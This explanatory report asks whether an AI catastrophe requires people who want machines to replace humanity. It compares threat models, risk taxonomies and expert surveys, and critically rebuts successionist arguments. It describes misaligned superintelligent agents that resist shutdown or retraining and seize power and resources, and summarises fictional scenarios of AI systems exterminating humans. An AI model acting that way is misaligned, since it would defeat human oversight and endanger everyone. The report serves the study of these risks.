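# Whether an AI catastrophe requires people who choose to replace humanity with machines

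## What the question asks

Many people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) think that it could cause human extinction. They disagree about how, including whether anyone would have to want it. Some technologists believe that machines ought to replace humanity, and some critics regard those technologists as the main danger. Other researchers worry about systems that pursue goals nobody meant to give them. If these researchers are right, a company could cause human extinction even if everyone who worked there wanted humanity to survive.

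The dispute reached a wide audience in the autumn of 2026. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. His post fed what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described as an online panic, as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. On October 5 Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people, as the philosopher Émile Torres recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026).

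### Agents, goals and alignment

An AI agent works toward a goal over many steps, running software, sending messages, checking the result and trying again, whereas a simple chatbot answers a question and stops. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science*, describes companies as shifting their effort toward general systems that can "autonomously act and pursue goals".

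*The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the extinction threat from AI, published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome. This definition doesn't require a mind with wishes, which the word "goal" misleadingly suggests. Stockfish, the top chess program, meets it. If an opponent blocks one line of attack, Stockfish finds another, and no move on the board will make it play less strongly. We can predict who will win the game without answering the philosophical question of whether Stockfish "really" wants to win.

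Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly every mental task. The chess engine Stockfish falls far short of this because it only plays chess. MIRI uses a slightly stricter definition, requiring AI to substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. It expects AI progress to continue past the human level without stopping there. One of its examples is AlphaGo Zero, which went from no knowledge of the board game Go to far beyond any human player in three days.

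Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. A system is misaligned when its goals differ from the intended ones. This can happen because developers specify the wrong goal and the system pursues it, or because they specify a good goal but training produces a system with a different one. MIRI considers the second problem more basic, since the choice of goal matters only once developers can reliably give a system a particular goal.

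Under this definition, a system is always aligned with somebody, so one that faithfully serves a user who wants humanity gone is aligned, even though it is also a disaster. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, argues that the founders of AI safety counted any future without a vast posthuman utopia as an existential catastrophe, and so by an "aligned" superintelligence they meant one that builds the utopia. That may well be fair to some of the founders, but using the word this way would confuse the present question, because it adds a view about what the future should contain to a word that engineers use for whether a machine does as intended. This report therefore uses the narrower sense.

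### What counts as a catastrophe

In this report, a catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. Such a loss would count even if everyone lived comfortably afterward. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could still rebuild and govern themselves.

This differs from the usual scholarly definition. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, defines existential risks as those that could bring "Earth-originating intelligent life" to an early end, or drastically and permanently ruin its prospects. Machines built on Earth are arguably Earth-originating intelligent life. If humans died out and their machines flourished for a billion years, an advocate of replacement could say that no existential catastrophe had taken place. Under a definition in terms of humans, that outcome would count as a catastrophe.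 Whether it would be bad is a further question, which the advocates dispute and which needs its own argument.

Omnicide is a narrower term that means the killing of all or almost all humans. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses it for violent or abrupt ends and excludes a slow decline through falling birth rates. A plague that killed all but a few hundred thousand people would be an omnicide, even though the species might recover and avoid extinction.

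### The two threat models

In the first threat model, the danger comes from people who believe in successionism, the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place, even if humans die out. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that the view has gained ground among technologists over the past decade, and describes its holders as thinking it wrong even to align machines with human values. The fear is that such people have the jobs, money or public office to steer AI toward a world that doesn't need humans, and that they will do so. This could happen even if the machines worked exactly as instructed. Nobody knows how many successionists hold such positions. Vox found staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at a successionist gathering, which shows interest inside the major labs, though some of them may have rejected its premise.

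The second threat model doesn't require anyone to hold such a conviction. Companies want agents that can finish long and difficult tasks, and a system that can do so must keep going when something gets in its way. Engineers train such a system by rewarding behaviour that looks right, rather than writing its goals line by line, so the resulting goal may resemble the intended one only in situations that training covered. If the system is a superintelligence, people who might switch it off or retrain it are obstacles to its goal, and more power and resources help with almost any goal. Human extinction follows as a side effect or a precaution. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in aggressively and soon, though the structure of the argument doesn't depend on that extreme estimate.

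People also make many choices in the second model. They fund the laboratory, start the training run and release the product, and some of them do so believing that the result may cause a catastrophe. This is knowing risk-taking. It deserves blame, perhaps a great deal, but the people who take the risk do not want the catastrophe.

Two further routes fit neither model neatly. In a handover, people deliberately give AI lasting control over society, usually in the hope that humans will live well under it. An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, that he expected permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, which he didn't prefer but considered much better than everyone dying. In gradual disempowerment, humans slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any takeover. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's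 *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* who worked on gradual disempowerment says that extinction is not guaranteed but could be more likely than not, and that it could come through either a sudden "rogue AI" event or this slow decline.

### Necessity and main threat

People who blame successionists for the danger could be making either of two claims. The necessity claim is that no AI catastrophe can happen unless someone chooses to replace humanity. The weaker main-threat claim is that people who favour replacement account for most of the risk.

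House fires illustrate the difference between saying that a cause is always required and saying that it is the most common one. A single fire that starts in old wiring, in a locked house with the family away, disproves the claim that houses burn only when somebody sets them alight. It doesn't disprove the claim that arsonists cause most of a town's fires, which can only be settled by counting. That claim would be false if arsonists had set three of the town's twenty house fires last year. If they had set seventeen, it would be true, and the town should probably hire a detective before it hires more electricians.

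A landlord who knew that the wiring was bad and rented out the house anyway made a choice, and people may have died because of it, but he is not an arsonist. The councillor could make the first claim true by stretching "arson" to cover the landlord, then the electrician, then whoever decided to install electricity, but the claim would then be uninformative. The same temptation exists with AI, because humans build it and so every AI catastrophe involves human choices somewhere. The necessity claim has content only if "choosing to replace humanity" means something narrower than choosing to build AI.

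Let C be an AI catastrophe, and let R mean that somebody's choice to replace humanity was part of what caused it. The necessity claim is that C without R is impossible. The main-threat claim is that P(R | C), the probability of R given that C happens, is greater than one half. A single coherent route to catastrophe without R refutes the necessity claim, even if the route is unlikely. The main-threat claim is about proportions. The town's fire brigade can work out proportions from its records of past fires, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count, so anyone who asserts or denies the main-threat claim is relying on a forecast.

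### Who holds them

No serious author appears to assert the necessity claim in its strict form. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, comes closest. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he reports that his team looked for ways AI could kill every human and found none that could happen by accident. Something would have to aim at extinction, but it could be the AI itself, and Vermeer grants that people might unintentionally create a system with the necessary objective and abilities. He therefore doesn't require any human to intend extinction. His team also studied only complete extinction. A comment on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the RAND work, points out that killing everyone gets much easier once humans have lost control, and that a system in control would not need to do it quickly.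 Under the definition used here, the catastrophe would already have happened before the extinction.

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026), a fierce critic of successionism, objects that the label covers too few people. Torres argues that many in Silicon Valley reject successionism but still want posthumans to supersede the biological species, provided those posthumans are transformed versions of themselves, such as minds uploaded to computers. Counting them all would enlarge the group that favours replacement and make the main-threat claim easier to defend. But Torres also describes people who want posthumans and ordinary humans to live side by side, and predicts that ordinary humans would die out anyway because they would be useless to the posthumans and in their way. If that prediction is right, humanity could disappear through the plans of people who wanted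 it to survive, which is evidence against strict necessity.

Doubts about misalignment don't show that an AI catastrophe requires successionists either. According to Torres, the psychologist Steven Pinker is sceptical that a superintelligence would want to kill everyone. Someone who agrees with Pinker rejects one route to catastrophe, but that leaves open whether the other routes require a successionist.

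Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, defends the main-threat claim or something very close to it. He introduced the word "successionism" in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He put the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at about 85%. Of this, 35 percentage points were for losing control of one of the first systems with general human-level ability. The other 50 were for a slower process in which industries automate until the economy no longer needs people, while a small but increasingly powerful minority accepts where this leads. In a later reply to a reader, Critch called the slower process "caused by successionism" and explained that if a loss of control comes first and then leads to the same industrial decline, he counts it under the 35.

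By this count, successionism accounts for 50 of 85 points, or about 59% of the risk. Critch therefore accepts the main-threat claim, but only over the longer run. In the same exchange, he wrote that loss of control is the more likely cause of an extinction completed by 2035. He rejects the necessity claim because the other 35 points come from causes other than successionism.

The 59% figure deserves little weight because its inputs are one man's judgement. His estimate that between 1% and 10% of AI developers feel all right about human extinction comes from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, which is more than most people have to go on but is not a survey. Rudolf Laine's *Alignment and succession*, an essay that argues against successionism but finds some noble cultural currents behind it, describes successionists as apparently few, though growing in influence among the people who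 matter most to AI development. MIRI's forecast puts the chance of catastrophe from unintended goals above 90%, with all other outcomes, including survival, sharing the rest.

The definition of a successionist matters even more than the numbers. Critch includes people who foresee human extinction and merely tolerate it, which is much weaker than wanting it or thinking it right. If just 7.5 of the 50 points he assigns to successionists belong to people who only tolerate extinction or don't foresee it, the successionist share falls to 42.5, half of his total of 85, and his claim that successionists are the main threat fails on his own figures. A commenter on Critch's essay gave a reason to think some of the points do belong to such people. The commenter argued that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power, so the obstacle would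 be a lack of agreement that extinction was coming and on which policies would stop it.

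## Sorting AI catastrophes by what people intended

Critch's figure of 59% depends on his decision to count people who tolerate human extinction along with people who want it. Any estimate of how much of the danger is deliberate requires a similar decision. Several groups of researchers have sorted AI disasters by what people intended, and the same disaster can count as deliberate in one scheme and accidental in another.

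### A decision tree for omnicide

Critch and Tsimerman classify omnicides involving AI as unintentional or intentional, depending on whether there was an intent to kill. They divide the intentional ones by who held that intent: states, institutions such as companies, individuals, or the AI itself. They illustrate each of the five resulting categories with a short fictional scenario.

In the scenario about states, rival governments put drone fleets in charge of their borders and program them with "red lines". Each violation sets off an automatic counterattack, leaders can't back down without looking weak, and the war kills almost everyone. In the scenario about institutions, robotics companies around the world fight their own governments. After a government attacks one of them, another releases a pathogen, having kept a private vaccine to protect its employees and to bargain with. In the scenario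 about individuals, small groups of terrorists use simulated worlds to rehearse killing all humans until they have fixed the problems in their plan. In the AI scenario, systems that run most companies build an economy that doesn't need people, then harvest the remaining humans as fuel and building material.

The tree is exhaustive because the opening question has only two answers and any intent to kill must belong to a human or an AI. A human with that intent acts for a state, for some other organisation, or for neither. The scenario on the "individuals" branch concerns a relatively small group. For the tree to be complete, that branch must also include a leaderless mass movement that wanted everyone dead, since such a movement would not be an institution.

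The branches can still overlap. In one war, a president might order a massacre while a company releases a poison for its own reasons. Critch and Tsimerman put each case on the earliest branch that fits, in the order unintentional, states, institutions, individuals, AI, so this war belongs to states. Because AI comes last, its branch holds only the omnicides in which an AI meant to kill and no human did. The rule gives each case a single branch, but it would bias a count, because one general's murderous orders are enough to move a case from the AI branch to the states branch even if the AI did most of the killing independently.

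In criminal law, someone who tries to kill one person and kills a bystander instead is still a murderer, because the intent transfers to the actual victim. In a footnote, Critch and Tsimerman apply this doctrine of transferred intent to whole populations. If somebody means to kill some people and this causes nearly everyone to die, they classify the entire omnicide as intentional.

The drone war and the pathogen both count as intentional because of this rule. No head of state in the first scenario wanted humanity to end, and the company in the second wanted its own employees to live. If "intentional" required an intent to kill everyone, both would be accidents. Only the terrorists are humans who want everybody dead. Some of them want to punish humanity for past evils, while others want to end suffering, to feel ultimate power, or to bring about a "fresh start" in which AI replaces humans.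 Successionism, the last of these, is thus one motive out of four on one branch out of five. "Intentional omnicide" therefore has little to do with choosing to replace humanity, though this count doesn't measure how likely successionism is.

Transferred intent is also hard to apply consistently. The AI scenario includes a world war between people who accept the AI systems as their government and people who reject them. A large part of humanity dies in it, and the soldiers presumably meant to kill. The AI systems end the war in charge and later exterminate the survivors. It seems defensible to treat the extermination either as a result of the war or as a separate act. The rule moves the case to one of the human branches under the first reading and leaves it in the AI branch, where the paper puts it, under the second.

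### Sorting by what the makers expected

An earlier tree, in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), focuses on the people who made the technology rather than whoever did the killing. It covers every harm to society as a whole, from addictive products to extinction. Its method comes from safety engineers, who start with a failure they want to avoid and split it into cases until they have covered every possibility.

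"TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI" sorts harms first by whether a unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, is mainly accountable for the technology. If no such group exists, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. If there is such a group, the category depends on what it expected and intended. The harm is "bigger than expected" if the group expected no major impact on society, and "worse than expected" if it expected a major impact but no substantial risk. If the group saw the risk but didn't intend the harm, it showed "willful indifference". Intended harm counts as weaponization, by criminals or by states.

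The two trees differ on the event that MIRI fears most, in which a company trains a superintelligence that ends up with goals nobody gave it and kills everyone. Critch and Tsimerman classify this as an intentional omnicide because the AI intends it. *TASRA* has no branch for an AI's own intent, so it classifies the event by what the company believed. The harm was worse than expected if the managers thought the system was safe, and it was willful indifference if they knew it was not. Both classifications are correct, but the company's beliefs matter more for deciding whether a catastrophe requires people who want one.

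"Indifference" poorly describes some of the people it covers. Critch and Russell's example is a company that keeps a profitable testing system running after employees warn that it may be harming users. A founder who dreads extinction but builds the system anyway, because a rival would otherwise build it first, belongs in the same category. Successionists fit even less well. The tree sorts cases by whether the makers expect a substantial risk to society, and someone who regards replacement by machines as progress might sincerely say they don't. Whoever does the sorting then has to decide whose idea of harm applies.

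In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort risks by three causes: misuse by people, misalignment of AI systems, and systemic effects that no single actor intended. They treat companies' indifference to known risks, along with races and accidents, as a factor that makes every category worse. This is sensible for someone deciding where to intervene, but counting the catastrophes in each category would not show how many involved people who knew the danger.

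### Why counting listed risks doesn't settle it

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the largest attempt to classify AI risks by cause. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 published documents and records which entity causes each risk (a human, an AI or something else), whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after the system's release. Of the 1,480 risks the team could code this way, 35% were intentional, 35% were unintentional, and 30% had no clearly specified intent. Humans caused 38% and AI systems 42%, and the other 20% were ambiguous or due to an interaction between the two.

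Slattery and colleagues use "intentional" for any expected outcome of pursuing a goal, including side effects that somebody foresaw and didn't want, so their roughly even split between intentional and unintentional risks is not a split between deliberate and accidental harm. They also treat AI systems as capable of intent. In their breakdown by entity, humans acting intentionally account for a total of roughly 23% of the risks, so about a third of the intentional ones have no clearly human cause. Most of the listed risks, such as plagiarism, offensive text and biased loan decisions, are far from catastrophic.

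Even with a better definition, the share of entries describing a type of risk wouldn't be its probability, because each entry is only a description in a document. If ten documents mention deepfake scams and one mentions nuclear war, the list has ten entries for scams and one for war, regardless of how likely either is. If an author divides fraud into five subtypes, the list gains five entries even though fraud is no more common. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture likelihood or severity, and they coded each risk as its original authors presented it.

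The shares also depend on which documents are counted. An earlier count, reported by MIT's Sloan School of Management, attributed 51% of the risks to AI systems and 34% to humans. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covers real events, tags 51% of reported incidents as intentionally caused, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so the high share of deliberate fraud among them is weak evidence about what would cause an extinction.

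The number of entries a risk has in the repository can be a poor guide to its probability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts that used the same 24 risk categories. Over three anonymous rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Competition between AI developers or states makes up only 1% of the repository's entries, but the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. Weapons and cyberattacks have about five times as many entries, but the experts put their chance at only 21.0%.

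The survey comes closer to the question than the list does. On average, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks, which are deliberate uses of AI, a 21.0% chance of causing a catastrophe, and gave AI pursuing its own goals about 17%. The 95% interval for weapons runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, so the experts' answers don't clearly separate the two. But Saeri and colleagues set a much lower bar for catastrophe, at more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The categories also overlap, so adding the percentages wouldn't show each one's share. The experts gave at least a 10% chance to 18 of the 24 categories, which already adds up to at least 180%. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the results are averages of what experts believe, not measured frequencies.

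### A graded scale of intent

A classification can cover every case and still be useless for a given purpose. Critch and Russell point out that sorting disasters by whether they fall on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. The omnicide tree is far more useful than that, but it has no separate categories for three kinds of human choice that matter here.

People could want machines to replace humanity without wanting anyone killed. For example, a movement could persuade people to stop having children so that machines would replace them, and humanity would die out without any killing. Critch and Tsimerman set such declines aside, partly because killings are more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent.

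The classification also has no place for a handover made in good faith. If people give AI lasting control and then live comfortably with no way to take it back, that is a catastrophe in the sense used here, but not an omnicide. If the AI later kills them, the case goes on the AI branch, and the classification leaves out the decision to hand over power.

The same happens when people knowingly take a risk. If two laboratories each release a system that kills everyone, both cases go on the AI branch, even if one laboratory's staff thought there was a 20% chance of this and the other's never considered it.

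A scale that covers these choices can have five grades, ordered by how much of the outcome people intended. The first grade covers people who try to replace humanity with AI, whether by killing or by gentler means. The second covers people who intend to kill for some other reason, such as victory or revenge. The third covers people who hand over control in good faith, intending to transfer power but wanting humans to live well. The fourth covers knowing risk-takers, who believe their system may cause a catastrophe but go ahead, hoping it won't. The fifth covers people making ordinary decisions, such as automating a department or buying from the cheapest supplier, who neither want a catastrophe nor seriously expect one.

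The order doesn't rank cases by blame. A parliament that hands over power after honest deliberation is higher on the scale than a founder who gambles with everyone's life at odds of one in five, but the founder may well deserve more blame.

The people Critch describes as tolerating extinction are the hardest to classify. If everyone were offered a certain way to prevent the catastrophe without any sacrifice, a person who wants humanity replaced would refuse it, a knowing risk-taker would accept at once, and someone who merely tolerates extinction might not care enough to respond. Such people belong between the top grade and knowing risk-taking, and anyone who reports a share for "successionists" should say whether it includes them.

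Real cases will also mix grades of intent, just as Grey and Segerie expect most AI risks to mix causes. A company full of people who knowingly take risks may employ one engineer who wants machines to take over. A rule that starts at the top of the scale and stops at the first match would classify the case by his intent, even if the company would have released the same system without him. Using the highest grade of intent that affected whether the catastrophe happened is more informative. The engineer's intent would then count if he secretly disabled a safeguard that would have stopped the system, but not if he wrote enthusiastic posts about posthumans and otherwise did the same work as his colleagues.

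### How the definition changes the answer

The following numbers are invented, and they serve only to show the arithmetic. Take 100 possible futures, all equally likely. In 90 of them, humans survive and keep power over their own future. The other 10 are catastrophic:

- 1 comes from people who wanted humanity replaced.
- 1 comes from people who intended to kill for other reasons.
- 2 come from a handover that went wrong.
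- 4 come from misaligned systems whose builders knew the risk.
- 2 come from drift, through ordinary decisions.

The share of catastrophes that counts as deliberate depends on how far down the scale the word reaches:

| What counts as deliberate | Catastrophes included | Share of all 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wanting humanity replaced | 1 | 10% |
| The above, plus killing for other reasons | 2 | 20% |
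| The above, plus handover in good faith | 4 | 40% |
| The above, plus knowing risk-taking | 8 | 80% |

Two people could agree about every one of these futures and still disagree about whether 10% or 80% of the catastrophes are deliberate. More than half of that gap comes from whether they count knowing risk-taking as deliberate, which raises the share from 40% to 80%. Counting the two cases of drift as well would raise it to 100%, but then "deliberate" would mean only that humans had been making decisions.

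The wider definitions add little support to the claim that people who favour replacement are the main threat. The killers in the second row want victory or revenge, so they don't count toward it. Even if a handover counts as replacing humanity as the ruler of the world, if not as a species, only 3 of the 10 catastrophes would qualify. Tolerance of replacement matters more. If the builders in 2 of the 4 misalignment cases would have been content to see humans go, and if the catastrophes depended on that attitude, counting them with the people who wanted replacement would raise the share from 10% to 30%.

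The omnicide tree can also give 80% for these futures, but for a different reason. Suppose all ten catastrophes end in omnicide, the people who wanted replacement used violence, and the AI systems in the handover and misalignment cases killed on purpose. Critch and Tsimerman would then classify 8 of the 10 as intentional, although humans would have meant to kill in only 2 of those 8.

Relabelling these catastrophes doesn't make any future safer. If everyone who wanted humanity replaced gave up the idea and nothing else changed, 9 of the 100 futures would still be catastrophic. If people instead refused to build any system they believed might cause a catastrophe, 6 would be, provided that the 4 futures this changed then went well. Critch would presumably distribute the ten catastrophes differently. Someone who put 6 of them in the top row would be right, on those numbers, to call successionists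 the main threat under even the narrowest definition. That disagreement would be about what people are likely to do, so choosing a definition can't settle it.

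## The arguments for letting machines replace humanity

People who want machines to replace humanity generally think it would be an improvement, or at least a natural development, rather than a disaster, and several have explained why. The conclusion of each argument matters here as much as its soundness. Anyone who acted on an argument that humans should die out would be causing the most deliberate kind of catastrophe, while an argument that extinction would be tolerable only gives people less reason to prevent it.

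### Wanting extinction, accepting it, and wanting to change

In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on the "worthy successor", his term for an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. An earlier one he held in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge drew about 100 people, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). Sigal Samuel attended the New York event for Vox. When the former congressman Brad Carson said there that AI could remain a tool, Faggella told him that most people in the room disagreed, which probably wouldn't be true anywhere else in the country.

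The attendees also disagreed with each other. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that humans should merge with AI and let it direct the evolution of both. A researcher from a major AI company said he was okay "on the cosmic level" with no humans surviving, because AI systems learn from human writing and so the human spirit would live on.

The biologist wants humans transformed. The researcher accepts human extinction for the sake of something he values more, but that doesn't mean he would try to cause it. Samuel had agreed to name only the keynote speakers, so her readers can't tell what the researcher works on or whether his opinion affects his work.

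Fewer people seem to want extinction itself. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017) that people should engineer their own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can have the planet's resources.

### Machines as humanity's children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was an early champion of the evolutionary argument. "This is the end," he wrote in 1987, in an essay that looked forward to machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants", as Wright recounts in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (2026). In his book *Mind Children*, Moravec described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he denied that this would be oblivion. His argument goes roughly like this:

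1. Evolution has produced more and more intelligent forms of life, and intelligent machines are the next.
2. Machines that grow out of human culture are humanity's descendants, even without human genes.
3. Parents should want their children to surpass them and should eventually make way for them.
4. Humanity should therefore welcome its replacement by machines.

To support the comparison with evolution, *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) matches machines to animals. Moravec wrote that industrial machinery without computers behaved about as flexibly as a single-celled organism, and that the best robots of the day resembled simple invertebrates. He expected computing power to increase a thousandfold within the decade, making reptile-like robots possible.

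In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, described four stages of the universe, in which dust becomes stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life gives rise to designed minds. He said that animals and people can copy themselves without understanding how they work, but people will be able to understand and improve the minds they design. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, a movement for building AI as fast as possible, also appeals to the universe's tendency toward intelligence. According to Vox, he has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

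All these versions are flawed because coming next doesn't make something good. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and concludes that people should embrace it with courage and pride. That doesn't follow, just as the fact that tumour cells out-reproduce the cells around them is no reason to let them grow. Evolution doesn't determine which of its products ought to survive, so anyone who claims that machines would be better than people has to give some other standard and defend it.

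The comparison with children is more appealing, because many people hope their children will outdo them. But Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, promised machines that "will grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values". Alignment researchers are trying to make machines share human goals and values, but they don't know how to guarantee it. If a company trains a system that ends up with an unrelated goal and kills everyone in pursuit of it, that system doesn't fit Moravec's description of a child. Anyone who accepts his argument should therefore be as worried about misalignment as someone who rejects it.

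Patel told Sutton that Nazis were humans, and that people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be alarmed about handing over power to them, even if they were family. He also doubted that people would fully understand the machines. This weakens Sutton's contrast between copying and design, because engineers train today's systems and then have to investigate what they have made, which is more like raising a child than drawing up a blueprint. Ordinary parents also make way for their children by growing old, which is very different from being wiped out by them.

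### Page, Musk and speciesism

In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of being a speciesist. Page thought people should let digital minds take over, and Musk disagreed. Page objected that Musk would treat some forms of life as inferior merely because they were made of silicon, according to the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017).

In the 1970s, the philosopher Peter Singer popularized the word "speciesism" for ignoring an animal's suffering because the animal isn't human. Page's argument extends the idea to machines. If species is as irrelevant to a being's moral worth as race is, then wanting the future to belong to humans is a prejudice, and decent people should give it up.

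Singer's principle requires people to give equal weight to equal interests, so if a machine can suffer, its suffering matters. But the principle doesn't require people to let the machine replace them. Someone can believe that a pig's pain matters as much as a dog's without wanting pigs to replace people. People also don't wrong a machine by never building it, because a machine that never exists has no interests to neglect.

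A bolder reply is that people may favour their own kind without giving any further reason. In "The Human Prejudice" (2006), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who study humanity and conclude that the world would be better without it. He thought the only question left then would be which side you were on. Similarly, a mother who pulls her own child from a river before a stranger's doesn't first need to show that her child is more valuable.

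One objection to favouring humanity is that people have used loyalty to their own kind to excuse slavery and conquest. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" wherever someone appeals to them, to see whether the argument starts to sound like favouritism toward an arbitrary group. It often does, but not when the argument is against being replaced. North Americans who refused to die out and leave their continent to Europeans wouldn't be bigots, however happy the Europeans would be there. Loyalty to a group is a poor excuse for harming outsiders, but opposing replacement only requires it to justify the group's refusal to disappear.

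### Minds that would deserve the future more

Faggella's argument depends on what the machines are like. In his talk in New York, he asked the audience to think of consciousness as a flame, perhaps the most precious thing in the universe, and of humanity as the torch that currently carries it. AI might carry the flame much further and experience bliss that humans can't imagine. If so, he argued, people who care about the flame should be willing to pass it on. Insisting on the human species as it is would "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes".

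Shiller's argument is more exact:

1. If people can make the world much better for future generations at a fairly small cost to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do it.
2. People will probably be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits they choose, including lives much better than human ones.
3. Those beings could make better use of the resources that humans would otherwise consume.
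4. People should therefore arrange for humanity to die out and for artificial beings to take its place.

Replacing humanity could do little harm only if it involved no killing, for example if people stopped having children once the artificial beings were ready. Even then, many people would consider it an enormous loss to be the last generation.

In Vox, Samuel answers Faggella by asking to whom the successor would be more valuable. "Value isn't dispensed from some cosmic vantage point; it's always value to someone," she writes, and humans are valuable to themselves. Her reply rebuts the idea that the universe itself would be better off and that people owe it to the universe to give up their place. The machines' gain wouldn't compensate the humans, who would lose everything. But her reply doesn't show that a machine's happiness would count for nothing, because a happy machine would be someone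 too.

Even if machine minds do matter more than human ones, the argument only supports creating them. Getting rid of humans requires the further claim that there isn't room for both. Less than a billionth of the Sun's light falls on the Earth, and machines wouldn't need air or soil, so they could leave humans the planet and still have nearly everything. Shiller could correctly answer that the Earth would support some additional happy machines, but the argument would then imply that every human should give up everything for a tiny addition to what the machines already had.

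Sutton has argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that humans shouldn't resist the rise of AI, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. He may well be right about slavery if the systems have experiences and wishes of their own. But people can also avoid enslaving such systems by not creating them, and this is the safer choice if the only alternatives are owning them and being replaced by them.

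Faggella's word "worthy" also implies a condition, since an AI without conscious experience would put out the flame he wants to protect. By his own standard, it would be reckless to release a superintelligence before anyone can tell whether it is conscious or what its goals are.

### Whether it matters who inherits the future

Barnett's main argument is against people who want to slow down AI for the sake of the far future. They reason that an extinction would destroy everything humanity might achieve over millions of years, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth a long delay. Barnett agrees that this reasoning holds for an asteroid, which would leave no civilisation behind. But if AI systems killed everyone and took over, civilisation might continue without humans and spread through the galaxy. Utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible no matter whose it is, would have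 to show that this civilisation would contain less wellbeing than a human one. Barnett says that they rarely try, and that their real motive is a preference for their own species.

He doesn't want humans to die out, which he says would be terrible for everyone alive at the time. He wants to build AI quickly partly for the sake of living people, many of whom will die of diseases that advanced AI might cure. He would consider delay rational if the chance of extinction were above 50%, but if it were below about 15%, he thinks pressing ahead would be more practical. Some AI researchers put the chance at 10%, which is below that lower threshold, and others put it at 20%, which is above it. His conclusion is therefore closer to accepting a known risk than to wanting humanity replaced.

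One of Barnett's critics replied that AI systems probably won't care about what humans care about, so a universe run by them would be worse by human standards. Barnett answered that this assumes human standards are the right ones. But the objection also works by utilitarian standards. Many humans care about suffering, and some would spend a great deal to prevent it. A system with an arbitrary goal, such as solving as many equations as possible, might fill the galaxy with computers that feel nothing, or that suffer, because wellbeing plays no part in its goal. Barnett would say that nobody has shown that AI systems will have goals like this. He recommends suspending judgement, since an AI civilisation could be far better or far worse than a human one.

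Suspending judgement is a good reason not to do something irreversible, and the uncertainty about consciousness shows why. Let a human future be worth 1. Let *p* be the probability that the machines would be conscious, and let *v* be the value of their future if they are. If they aren't conscious, their future is worth 0. Replacing humanity now has an expected value of *pv*. Alternatively, people could find out first and step aside only if the machines turned out to be conscious. If *v* is greater than 1, the expected value of waiting is

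*pv* + (1 − *p*) − the cost of the delay.

Suppose *p* is 0.3 and *v* is 10. Replacing humanity now is worth 3, and waiting is worth 3.7 minus whatever value the delay destroys. Waiting is better unless the delay destroys more than 0.7, which is about 19% of the 3.7. If the future lasts a billion years and its value is spread evenly, a century's delay destroys only a ten-millionth of that value.

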